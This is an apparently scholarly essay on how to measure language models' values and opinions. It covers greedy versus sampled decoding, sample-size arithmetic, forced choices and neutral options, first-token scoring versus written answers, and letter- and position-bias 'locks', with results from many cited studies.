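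Averaging alone may explain part of the improvement. A national average usually falls between two options, and the average of many sampled answers can too, but a greedy answer has to be one of the options. The experiment's format may also have magnified the effect of reasoning. The models answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so an unusual argument early in the single greedy run could influence many later answers.

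A model can match every average and still combine its answers in a way that people don't. Suppose half of a population wants religion to play a larger role in society, and half thinks that mothers of young children should stay at home. If 35 per cent hold both views, 35 per cent hold neither and 30 per cent hold just one, the correlation between the views is 0.4. A model that answers "yes" to both questions in half its runs and "no" to both in the other half matches both averages, but its correlation is 1 because it never answers "yes" to just one question, as 30 per cent of the population would.

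Libovický's self-correlation distance detects this kind of mismatch. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for the human data and across runs for a model, treating each run as one respondent. The distance between the two tables of correlations is the Frobenius norm of their difference, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching entries. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 between the United States and the other five countries in his study, and from 1.17 to 2.13 between the United States and the models when prompted in English.

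Mistral with reasoning and sampling came closest to the American averages, at a distance of 0.022, but its self-correlation distance was 1.62. Its answers were too strongly correlated with each other, as in the invented example. LLaMA 3 with the same setup was further from the averages, at 0.059, but its correlations were closer to the human pattern, with a self-correlation distance of 1.29. Greedy decoding gives no value for this measure because a single run is like a survey with one respondent. All four models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger current models may behave differently.

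### How many replies are enough?

If a model gives an answer with probability p, the share of n independent sampled replies with that answer will vary around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 40, this is √(0.25/40), or about 0.08. An observed share of 50 per cent would then be compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.66. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many replies:

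| Replies to one prompt | Standard error at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.025 |

The number of replies needed depends on the question. Ten are usually enough to tell the model at 0.51 from the one at 0.99. The model at 0.99 would give ten "A" replies in a row about 90 per cent of the time, and the model at 0.51 only about once in 840 attempts. Showing that the model at 0.51 favours "A" at all takes far more replies, because its lead over an even split is only 0.01. Getting the standard error down to half of that lead takes about 10,000.

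Detecting rare answers also takes many replies. If a model endorses an extreme position in 1 per cent of its replies, a researcher who samples 40 has about a two in three chance of missing it, and would need 299 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Greedy decoding would never show it, but a product that samples would produce it about 10,000 times in a million conversations. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, a polemic against deterministic output, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) emphasise such cases and argue that researchers should aim for a stable distribution of answers instead of identical ones.

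Measures that use the whole distribution need more samples than those that use averages. In Libovický's experiment, the squared difference settled after about 100 runs, while the KL divergence needed several hundred. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between common and rare outcomes when they had models assign probabilities to 300 American airports as travel destinations. The leading destinations settled within a few runs, but for trips from Indianapolis the number of different destinations rose from 19 in one run to 32 over 20 runs. Each run produced a whole list of probabilities, so 20 runs contain far more information than 20 one-letter answers.

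More replies to one wording can't replace more wordings. Suppose the probability of "yes" averages 0.5 over all reasonable wordings of a question but varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a researcher picks w wordings at random and draws n replies to each, the standard error of the estimated average is

√(0.2²/w + 0.21/(wn))

where 0.21 is the average of p(1 − p) over the wordings. With one wording and 1,000 replies, the error is 0.20, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. With ten wordings and ten replies to each, it is 0.08, for a tenth of the replies. The same reasoning applies to test items. A thousand replies about one white lie can establish the model's answer to that item very precisely, but they contain little information about its general attitude to honesty.

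### When greedy output is the right thing to measure

Sampling doesn't automatically reveal a model's true distribution, because the results also depend on chosen settings such as temperature. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats greedy decoding and temperature sampling as solutions to the same problem, which balances the expected score of the chosen token against a penalty for concentrating probability on too few tokens. The penalty's weight increases with temperature and is zero in greedy decoding.

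Common sampling settings can have the same effect as greedy decoding on some questions. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 0.92 and 0.08. Nucleus sampling that keeps the smallest set of options with a total probability of at least 0.9 would then keep only the first, so the second would never appear. Libovický's settings would have this effect if the software applies the temperature first, as it usually does. Scherrer and colleagues avoided it by sampling from the full vocabulary at a temperature of 1.

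When questions have right answers, there is also a reason to choose the most probable one. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and these match their chances of being correct, greedy decoding is right 60 per cent of the time and sampling 52 per cent (0.6² + 0.4²). *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument for questions about images, where the models' answers were highly concentrated, and supports it with accuracy tests. The argument doesn't extend to questions about white lies, because they have no answer key.

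Greedy decoding can also be adequate for comparing conditions, even if the absolute values it gives are wrong. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked models what percentage a speaker has in mind when calling something "probable" or "unlikely". They used greedy decoding because it works with every model, including those whose probabilities are unavailable, and acknowledged that it shows nothing about the distribution of answers. The models gave higher percentages when the speaker's statement was true than when it was false, although only the speaker's confidence should have mattered. When they repeated the test at T = 1 with three OpenAI models, GPT-4o's average answer fell by 20 percentage points, but a gap of 11.4 points between true and false statements remained.

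Some products use greedy decoding. If a company uses a model at temperature zero to label posts as acceptable or harmful, its users receive only the most probable label, so a test of that product should use the same setting. A model that gives "harmful" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 would both label the post harmful, although a small change to the post could more easily reverse the first model's label.

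## What changes when a model may not decline or stay neutral?

On the white-lie item, about 20 of every 100 sampled replies open with something other than "A" or "B". Suppose that in eight of these the model says its answer depends on the lie, in six it argues for both sides, in four it treats the options as equally good, and in two it declines to answer. "It depends" is often a definite view with conditions, and treating the options as equally good is also a position. Arguing for both sides leaves the question open, and declining gives no position. A forced choice excludes all four kinds of answer, and their effect on the result depends on how the researcher forces the choice.

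### Three ways to force an answer

Adding an instruction such as "You must pick one of the two options" changes the input, so the model computes new probabilities. The 0.20 needn't be split between "A" and "B" in their old proportions. If nearly all of it moved to "B", the probabilities might become 0.47 for "A", 0.52 for "B" and 0.01 for everything else. The greedy answer would switch from "A" to "B", although the probability of "A" had hardly changed.

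First-token scoring leaves the model's probabilities alone and drops the 0.20 afterwards, which gives the familiar 0.575 and 0.425.

The researcher can also let the model write and then discard the invalid replies. If all of the 0.20 is invalid, this gives roughly the same split. But some hedges may end in a choice. If a quarter of them end by choosing the lie, a scorer who reads to the end counts 0.51 for "A" and 0.34 for "B", which rescales to 0.60 and 0.40. Greedy decoding produces only one reply per item, so discarding an invalid reply removes the whole item. A model that hedges on the most contested questions would then be scored only on the others.

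Some researchers instead fill the gap with a middle value, as Scherrer and colleagues did. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire to 72 models at temperature zero. It replaced any reply that couldn't be parsed with the neutral midpoint, so a refusal counted as a centrist answer. It also left out six models that didn't meet its criteria for refusals and completeness.

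The choice matters most when hedges are common. Suppose that on a second item the model gives "A" a probability of 0.06, "B" 0.04 and everything else 0.90:

| Treatment of the other replies | Share for "A", white-lie item | Share for "A", second item |
|---|---|---|
| First-token scoring, rescaled | 0.575 | 0.60 |
| Sampling, invalid replies discarded | about 0.575 | about 0.60 |
| Sampling, invalid replies set to the midpoint | about 0.56 | about 0.51 |

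Rescaling and discarding both make the second item look like the firmer "yes", although the model answers "yes" to it in only 6 per cent of its replies.

### What models replied without an instruction to choose

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues also tested how often models pick a side when nothing forces them to. They gave ten models the Political Compass Test with its four options listed but no instruction to choose one. A program counted a reply as valid if the model settled on a single option.

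They then added four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label". The second also required the model to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would lose their job if it didn't, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would die as well.

| Model | Valid replies without an instruction | Response to the four instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid under all four |
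| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 71.0% | Most valid replies under the mildest |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Complied with the two mildest, but not with the threats |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | Same pattern as Llama 2 13B |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 1 reply of 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | None | At least 80.6% valid, more with greater force |
| GPT-4, both versions | None | Few or no valid replies |
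| Zephyr 7B | None | Most valid replies under the mildest |

The percentages measure compliance, not whether a harsher instruction changed the side a model took. They show that the choice of instruction partly determines which models a researcher can test. This affects the older literature, because all 12 earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed tested some version of GPT-3.5, and ten used prompts meant to make the model choose. Those studies often didn't publish the exact wording.

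Röttger and colleagues also read 100 of the invalid replies, ten from each model. In 95 of them, there was a disclaimer that the model couldn't express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. Only six replies were refusals, while 63 contained arguments for both sides, 22 contained arguments for one side, and nine fitted none of these categories. The disclaimer was therefore usually part of a substantive reply. Scoring the 22 one-sided replies as invalid because they didn't name an option may have discarded recognisable positions.

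The sample has ten replies from each model, so Mistral's occasional hedges count as much as GPT-4's constant ones, and these shares don't describe all the invalid replies. The two annotators disagreed on how to classify 18 of the 100 replies, mostly about whether a reply was a refusal. Neither problem is large enough to overturn the main finding that balanced arguments far outnumbered refusals.

All ten models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones comes from tests with different designs. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya families with an instruction to give only one choice. In English, 0.3 to 1.8 per cent of the replies were unusable, but in Persian the rate was high for every model. The paper did not test the models without the instruction, so these figures show that newer models follow it in English,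 but not how they would have replied without it.

For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), researchers had six current models write about 107 political issues before the 2026 Swedish election, then classified the texts. When prompts were worded neutrally, most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, as were most of Claude's on 31. Grok took a side more often, and most of its texts supported the proposition on 50 issues. No model refused most of the time on any issue. Writing assistance is a different task from answering a questionnaire, but neutrality was again more common than refusal. These results suggest that a forced choice would hide much more of GPT's usual behaviour than of Grok's.

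### When the first token and the written answer disagree

First-token scoring can extract a letter even from a model that would refuse to answer. *My Answer is C* measured how often that letter does not match the written reply. It tested six instruction-tuned models on 414 American opinion-poll questions, presenting each question with its options in ten different orders. The models wrote their replies with greedy decoding, and a classifier labelled each reply as one of the options or a refusal.

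First-token scoring and the model's written answer disagreed on up to 66.2 per cent of answers for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 70B had the lowest rate among the Llama 2 models, at 13.3 per cent. Refusals explained much of the disagreement, and Llama 2 7B had the highest refusal rate, at 51.4 per cent. First-token scoring could have recorded refusals, because "Refused" was one of the options, but it missed those that the model wrote out as sentences. A considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals. For instance, a model might begin with "Sure" and then name a different option from the one whose letter had the highest first-token probability.

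Stricter instructions about the format reduced the mismatch for five of the six models, but showing an example could make it worse. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", first-token scoring gave "C" for about 85 per cent of Llama 2 70B's answers, compared with 32.1 per cent under an instruction to start with a single letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

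The sequel, *Look at the Text*, reports an extreme case in which Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in the moral scenarios section of the MMLU exam. First-token scoring can still produce a letter for each question, so the model can appear to have made a complete set of moral judgements.

The written answers were also more stable for most models. The researchers shuffled the options repeatedly and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is lower for more stable answers:

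| Model and test | First token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, opinion polls, loosest instruction | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, opinion polls, loosest instruction | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B, MMLU | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In the opinion-poll test, Mixtral was the only one of the six models whose first-token answers were more stable than its written answers. In the MMLU test, written answers had the largest advantage for models where the two methods often disagreed. The methods disagreed on 56.8 per cent of questions for Gemma and 10.2 per cent for Mistral.

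A model that refuses every time is perfectly stable, so these scores should be read with some caution. On the 895 moral questions, Llama 2 7B's written answers got the best possible score for freedom from position bias because it never chose an option. Some of its advantage on the opinion polls may also come from consistent refusals. Accuracy is a stronger reason than stability to read the written answer, since that is the answer a user would see.

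### Refusals that depend on the access path

A researcher can also force an answer by accident. The same model may decline a question or answer it depending on the client, the reasoning setting and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message.

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) wrote 18 dilemmas that set two values against each other, such as candour and care. They put each one to a model 40 times in Korean and asked for a single letter. Claude-opus-4-8 declined in 74 of 720 draws (10.3 per cent) through the raw API, which lets programs query a model directly. The reasons in its replies were that one letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation, or that the decision wasn't its to make. The same model never declined through Anthropic's subscription client.

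To test whether a system prompt could cause this difference, Won and colleagues added a generic one, written for an AI agent, to the raw API. Opus declined 85 of 720 times without the prompt and never with it. The prompt also changed the probability of choosing a given side by an average of 0.17 per dilemma. It didn't reproduce the choices made through the subscription client, whose own system prompt isn't public.

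This result doesn't support a general rule about clients. Anthropic's other three models in the study never declined through the raw API. One of them, Haiku 4.5, showed the opposite pattern to Opus, refusing or hedging through the subscription client in 26 replies to a single dilemma about pleasure and discipline.

Won and colleagues at first missed those 26 replies because their software accepted any "A" or "B" in a reply, so "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B" counted as a choice. This made Haiku appear to return the same letter regardless of which option it labelled, the fault that the study mainly examines. When the researchers accepted only replies that began with "A" or "B", 13 of the 39 were valid. With fewer replies to count, the standard error for that dilemma rose from about 0.08 to 0.14, assuming an even split.

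### Adding a neutral option

The most direct way to find out whether a forced choice creates a preference is to offer a neutral option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) did this to test a much-discussed claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They had based the claim on asking models to choose between saving lives in different countries.

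Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs, presenting each pair in both orders and repeating every comparison three times at a temperature of 1. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

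Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences are largely products of the question format. The experiment clearly shows that the ranking can't be described as GPT-4o's general position, but it doesn't show that the forced ranking was arbitrary. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a simple preference for the first or second country would have cancelled out, although three repeats leave some room for chance. The model may have a weak tendency that it expresses only when it has to choose.

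Other models vary widely in how often they take a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models, using greedy decoding, which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority. The models could also answer "equal" or "it depends", and they chose one of these two answers in 48.2 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Mahajan and colleagues count both as neutrality, but "it depends" is arguably the right answer to such a general question, so a high rate can reflect the vagueness of the question as much as any indifference in the model.

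Extra options can also change a model's answers even when the model doesn't choose them. *Look at the Text* added "Refuse", "I don't know" and "No correct answer" to the MMLU questions. For one model, this changed the first-token answer on nearly 70 per cent of questions. The new options never made up more than 14.2 per cent of a model's answers, so many of the changes were from one original option to another. The written answers changed less often than the first-token answers for every model except Mistral 7B.

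### What a forced side can reveal

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model picks a side only when forced to, researchers can't draw conclusions about the model from its choice. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) applies this argument to political leanings, using the example of an instruction-tuned model that gave balanced replies to all 84 prompts. A forced questionnaire doesn't allow balanced answers, so it can't distinguish a real lean to the left from default answers that happen to score as left-wing on those questions. Such defaults are a plausible explanation of earlier findings, but one model's balanced replies don't establish that explanation for other models.

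The reason to force a choice is that people and models can endorse honesty and kindness equally until the two conflict. Mahajan and colleagues point out that priorities are hard to infer without such trade-offs. A model that replies "both matter" to every question about white lies may still consistently favour one side when it has to write a message to a friend. Its neutrality could be a habit from training that hides the preference.

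Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested this with questions about social groups. They had ten open models choose between two options, in both orders, after reasoning step by step. They then added a third option, "Prefer not to answer", and examined the choices that remained. They measured bias as the gap between the shares of choices for each side, so 0 means an even split and 100 means that the model always chose the same side. The results for gender with Qwen3.5-27B, one of the models that changed most, were:

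| Test | Chose the neutral option | Gap without a neutral option | Gap among the remaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet (stereotyped or anti-stereotyped text) | 10.8% | 58.0 | 63.8 |
| RedditBias (similar, with text from Reddit) | 22.1% | 71.2 | 82.2 |
| DT-Tox (who is likelier to make a toxic statement) | 84.0% | 44.8 | 63.2 |
| BBQ (questions without enough information) | 98.6% | 10.4 | 3.0 |
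| DE-Gen (who should receive an advantage) | 98.0% | 10.4 | 4.0 |

On the toxic statements, the model usually declined, but when it did choose, it favoured one gender even more strongly than before. The 84 per cent therefore does not show that the model was fair. On BBQ and DE-Gen, by contrast, the model made almost no choices once it could decline, and the few it made were close to balanced.

Marcuzzi and colleagues call the neutral option's effect on the gap marginal and say it rarely exceeds five points. A count of their published results for gender shows an effect of at least five points in 23 of 50 combinations of model and test. The gap grew in ten of these and shrank in 13, and all 13 were on BBQ or DE-Gen. Their conclusion that forced choices reveal a lasting skew is therefore well supported for stereotypes and toxic statements, but much less so for BBQ and DE-Gen.

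They also looked at replies in which a model claimed to be choosing at random. A model that did so would pick the same content about half the time after the options swapped places. On StereoSet, the ten models picked the same content 58.6 to 81.8 per cent of the time. The researchers found these replies by searching for keywords, which they admit is fragile, but the result suggests that a model's choice can depend on the content of the options even when the model says it is random.

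Forced answers are weaker evidence, however, when the question is abstract. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values from its answers to the general questions, then compared that ranking with the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose in both formats. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could stay neutral on the general questions, probably because its forced answers to them had included many comparisons where it had no clear priority.

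A forced choice is informative if it stays the same when the options are reordered and the question is reworded. It is then evidence of what the model chooses when it must choose, which matters for a system that has to rank two job applicants. It isn't evidence that the model would take that side unprompted. Researchers can report the share of neutral or invalid replies alongside the split among the rest. The share of neutral replies can't replace the split, since Marcuzzi and colleagues found little relation between how often models declined and how skewed their other choices were.

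## Is the model choosing a position or a letter?

If a model picks "A" on the white-lie item because A stands for "yes", it should pick "B" when the two options are swapped. Many models keep answering "A", so their answer depends partly on the letter or on the option's place in the list. Greedy decoding can turn even a small preference of this kind into a clear-cut answer.

Suppose the checkpoint gives "A" a rescaled probability of 0.575 in the original order and 0.60 after the swap, when A means "no". Greedy decoding returns "A" both times, so one run records support for the lie and the other records opposition. If letter and content contribute separately to the log odds, a little algebra pulls them apart. Let b be the preference for "A" over "B" whatever they stand for, and c the preference for "yes" over "no":

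b + c = ln(0.575/0.425) ≈ 0.30

b − c = ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41

This gives b ≈ 0.35 and c ≈ −0.05, so the apparent lean towards "yes" was a preference for the letter "A". The model's preference about the content is slightly against the lie. Greedy decoding returns the same letter in both orders whenever |b| > |c|, so a weak letter preference is enough to decide any item where the model is nearly indifferent about the content.

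### Letters and places

In an ordinary list, A always comes first, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the first place. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, using exam questions and 20 models. They measured how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer, as a standard deviation across the letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that "B" might label the first option, only reduced it to 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0. Most of the bias therefore came from the letters. Some models, such as Llama 30B, still favoured certain places without the letters, and telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled didn't reduce the bias.

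Newer models are less affected by answer position on exams. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer to each of the four positions in turn, at temperature zero. When the models answered directly, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek-V4's gap from 8.1 to 1.5 points, though GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points on questions in Chinese.

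These results are only partly reassuring for tests of values. On an exam question that a model reliably gets right, c might be 3 or 4 nats, and a letter preference of 0.35 doesn't change the answer. But c is most likely to be small on a dilemma with two defensible answers.

### "Case 1" and "(A)"

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that preferences for certain answer labels had produced what looked like whole sets of moral preferences. They re-ran an experiment by Takemoto, who had asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each of the 50,000 scenarios had two options, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". With these labels, Llama 2 7B seemed to favour pets over humans and the old over the young. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios, nearly all of the model's preferences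 reversed.

The preferences reversed because almost every valid answer under the new labels was "(B)" and the options were not balanced. If they had been, a model that always gives the same answer should show no preferences. In the scenarios that set pets against humans, Case 1 favoured pets 6,278 times and humans 2,039 times. A model that tended to choose Case 1 would therefore appear to favour pets, and switching to the second option would reverse that apparent preference.

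Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios so that each attribute appeared about equally often in both cases, then tested four open models with two kinds of swap. One exchanged the labels and left the scenarios in place, so the list began with "Case 2". The other exchanged the scenarios and left the labels in place. The percentages show how often a model's choice of scenario changed. The first three rows are idealised models, added for comparison:

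| Model | Labels exchanged | Scenarios exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the content | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the same place | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the same label | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 78% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 19% |

Mistral's pattern fits a preference for a position much better than a preference for a label, although Oh and Demberg attribute it to the label. The other three models' patterns fit none of the simple types. All four models answered at temperature 0.6, so sampling noise accounts for some of the changes.

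The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave consistent answers across all 16 prompt variants in only 12.6 per cent of scenarios, although it was more consistent when the choice was between saving more lives and fewer. Changing only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", reversed 19.8 per cent of its choices.

### What is left after averaging over the orders

The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means presenting each option equally often under each letter and averaging the results. Two options need two orders. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough to put every option under every letter once, if each option moves along one place each time.

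Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied this remedy to 43 models and 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They used first-token scoring and rescaled the probabilities of the option letters. With the options in their original order, answers varied much more between models than between questions, which suggested that the content mattered little. All the models favoured "A", and those with a few billion parameters or fewer gave the same letter almost every time.

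When averaged over the orders, the answers of base models (those without further training to follow instructions) were spread almost evenly on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past 12 months, to which most Americans answer no. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more between questions but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4's answers resembled those of the American population more than any other model's did, but they were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

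This casts doubt on claims about whose opinions a model represents. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models were closest to people who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. In the polls they used, those groups' answers were the most evenly spread, so a model that answered at random would also have matched them best. The models in this experiment are now old, and *Look at the Text* points out that such findings concern first-token scores and may not hold for written answers.

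An even average can arise in two ways, though. A model may divide its answers evenly in each order, or it may answer "A" every time, so that each option is chosen only when it is labelled A. A study that reports only the average can't distinguish the two, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could because they also tracked the letters.

### Position lock

Won and colleagues, whose findings on refusals appear above, built their study around this ambiguity. They call it a position lock when a model returns the same letter whatever content stands behind it. Their procedure had four steps:

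1. They put their 18 dilemmas to nine models from five companies.
2. They split each model's 40 answers to a dilemma evenly between the two orders of the options.
3. For each dilemma they calculated P, the share of answers that chose the side they had designated as the first, whichever letter it carried.
4. They summarised each model by its extremity, the mean of |P − 0.5| × 2 over the dilemmas.

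Extremity is 1 if the model always takes the same side of each dilemma, and 0 if every P is 0.5. A low value does not necessarily mean that the model is moderate or undecided.

An invented model with four dilemmas shows the problem:

| Dilemma | P | Contribution | Letters in the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Always "A", then always "B" |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.86 | Nearly always "A", then nearly always "B" |
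| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | Always "B", then always "B" |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | Half "A" and half "B" in both |

The extremity is (1.00 + 0.86 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.465. Dilemmas 3 and 4 both contribute zero, but the model never responded to the content of dilemma 3, while its answers to dilemma 4 were evenly divided. We can distinguish the two cases only by checking which letters the model chose. Won and colleagues found a real case like dilemma 3, an item on which Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20 in both orders, which put its P at exactly 0.50.

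To count locks, they checked whether the majority letter was the same in both orders. An evenly divided model will sometimes pass this check by luck. If it answers "A" with probability 0.5, the chance of a 10–10 tie in 20 draws is C(20,10)/2²⁰ = 0.176. That leaves 0.824 to divide equally between a majority of "A" and a majority of "B", or 0.412 each. The chance of the same majority letter in both orders is therefore

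2 × 0.412² ≈ 0.339

An indifferent model would look locked on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash looked locked on all 18, far more than chance would explain. Opus looked locked on 11, which has a probability of about 0.017 under indifference. Claude Sonnet 5 looked locked on 9, which could easily be luck (probability about 0.12), and Won and colleagues leave its case undecided.

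The majority rule ignores the size of the majority, so it treats 11 "B"s out of 20 the same as 20 out of 20. Opus answered "B" 40 times in a row on that one item, which a model equally likely to pick either letter would do about once in a trillion attempts. Won and colleagues suggest an exact test on the letters chosen in each dilemma as an improvement. This would account for the size of the majority and could settle cases like Sonnet's.

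### The same model through another access path

The three models with the lowest extremity also had the most locks. Won and colleagues therefore retested them through other access paths (combinations of client, system prompt and reasoning setting). They first used each model as a typical user might, which for the Claude models meant Anthropic's subscription client. They then used the raw API, and finally a configuration that let the model reason before answering.

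| Model and measure | Original client | Raw API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, share locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Opus 4.8, extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5, share locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Sonnet 5, extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, share locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

DeepSeek has no middle value because it returned empty replies when it had no budget for reasoning. It showed the most striking change, from looking almost perfectly neutral through one client to taking clear sides on most dilemmas through another.

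Reasoning is less clearly the cause of the Claude models' results. Nearly all of their rise in extremity came with the switch from the client to the raw API, and reasoning was off in both. Enabling reasoning only reduced the number of dilemmas on which Opus locked from seven to four, and Opus reasoned on just 17.6 per cent of those draws. A later model, Claude Opus 5, had at most one lock in English at any of five effort settings, even those at which it never reasoned. In a separate run in Korean, with reasoning at maximum effort, it had three. So reasoning doesn't reliably explain which models lock, and the language of the prompt, or some other difference between the two runs, may also matter.

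The size of the shift depended on the client. GPT-5.5's choices moved by an average of 0.008 per dilemma between its usual client and the raw API, but by about 0.25 through a third client. Opus's choices moved by 0.31 between its client and the API, enough to switch its side on four dilemmas.

### Is a lock a fault or an answer?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a more charitable interpretation, which is that models learn to always pick "A" to express indifference when the format doesn't let them say so. In one example, GPT-4o picks "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and a sum of money, but consistently picks the car when the sum is smaller. If so, averaging a locked item's results across both orders correctly gives 0.5, which represents indifference.

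The example also suggests a way to check, which is to improve one option. If a modest improvement is enough to make the letter follow the content, the model was probably close to indifferent. If the letter stays the same even when one option is plainly better, the model isn't responding to the content. Indifference doesn't explain DeepSeek's results well, because the model would have to be indifferent on all 18 dilemmas through one client but have a preference on most of them through another. The change doesn't rule indifference out, though, because reasoning might have created preferences that weren't there before. A lock could well mean different things in different models.

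### What the measurements still support

Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas and the extremity correlated at −0.986, but most of this follows from the definitions. A fully locked dilemma has a P of 0.5 and adds nothing to extremity, so Opus, which was locked on 61 per cent of dilemmas, could hardly score above 0.39. It scored 0.34. The limit is approximate because a dilemma with the same majority letter in both orders can still have a P some way from 0.5, which is how DeepSeek reached 0.06 with every dilemma locked. Won and colleagues also describe the correlation as a structural consequence rather than a finding.

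How strongly a model commits on the unlocked dilemmas is more informative. Opus had an extremity of 0.62 on its seven, and Sonnet had 0.87 on its nine. These figures are probably a little high, because leaving out locked dilemmas also removes some on which the model was evenly divided.

A similar correction removed an apparent effect in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which tested whether models favour their own text. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to favour its own product descriptions less than those by other models, by 19.5 percentage points. But order alone decided 72 per cent of the choices involving its own descriptions and only 26 per cent of the others, which pulled the score for its own descriptions towards one half. Among choices that stayed the same when the order was reversed, the difference was 1.9 points in favour of its own descriptions.

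Full locking also can't explain disagreements in direction. If one model has a P of 0.9 on a dilemma and another has 0.1, neither is fully locked, because a fully locked model would have a P of 0.5. Won and colleagues counted a disagreement as robust only if both models were more than 0.1 away from 0.5. By this rule, GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 took opposite sides on ten of the 18 dilemmas. With a stricter margin of 0.16, which matches the sampling error for 40 draws, the total number of robust disagreements across all pairs of models fell from 136 to 113. These results apply only to the access paths used, since Opus could take opposite sides on the same dilemma when accessed through different paths.

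Won and colleagues used only eighteen dilemmas, which they wrote themselves and did not validate as a scale. They don't claim that the reasoning-enabled results show a model's true values. They claim only that a locked answer is not a valid measurement of a value, and that an answer that follows the content is valid under the conditions that produced it.

### One greedy answer in one order

A single greedy answer can't show whether a model is locked onto one letter or position, whatever the answer there says. If the model returns "B", it may have chosen the answer labelled B or just the letter, and running the same prompt a thousand times will return the same "B". *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) makes the same point about legal exams, where a model that favours one slot appears to recognise the right answer whenever it is in that slot.

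The researcher can test this by repeating the greedy run with the options swapped, which doubles the number of runs. If the letter changes, the choice followed the content. If it stays the same, the letter or its place in the list outweighed the content, although greedy decoding can't show by how much. With one greedy answer per order, each item's P can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so extremity is exactly one minus the share of locked items and adds no information. To separate the effect of the letter from that of its place, the researcher also needs a version that lists B before A.

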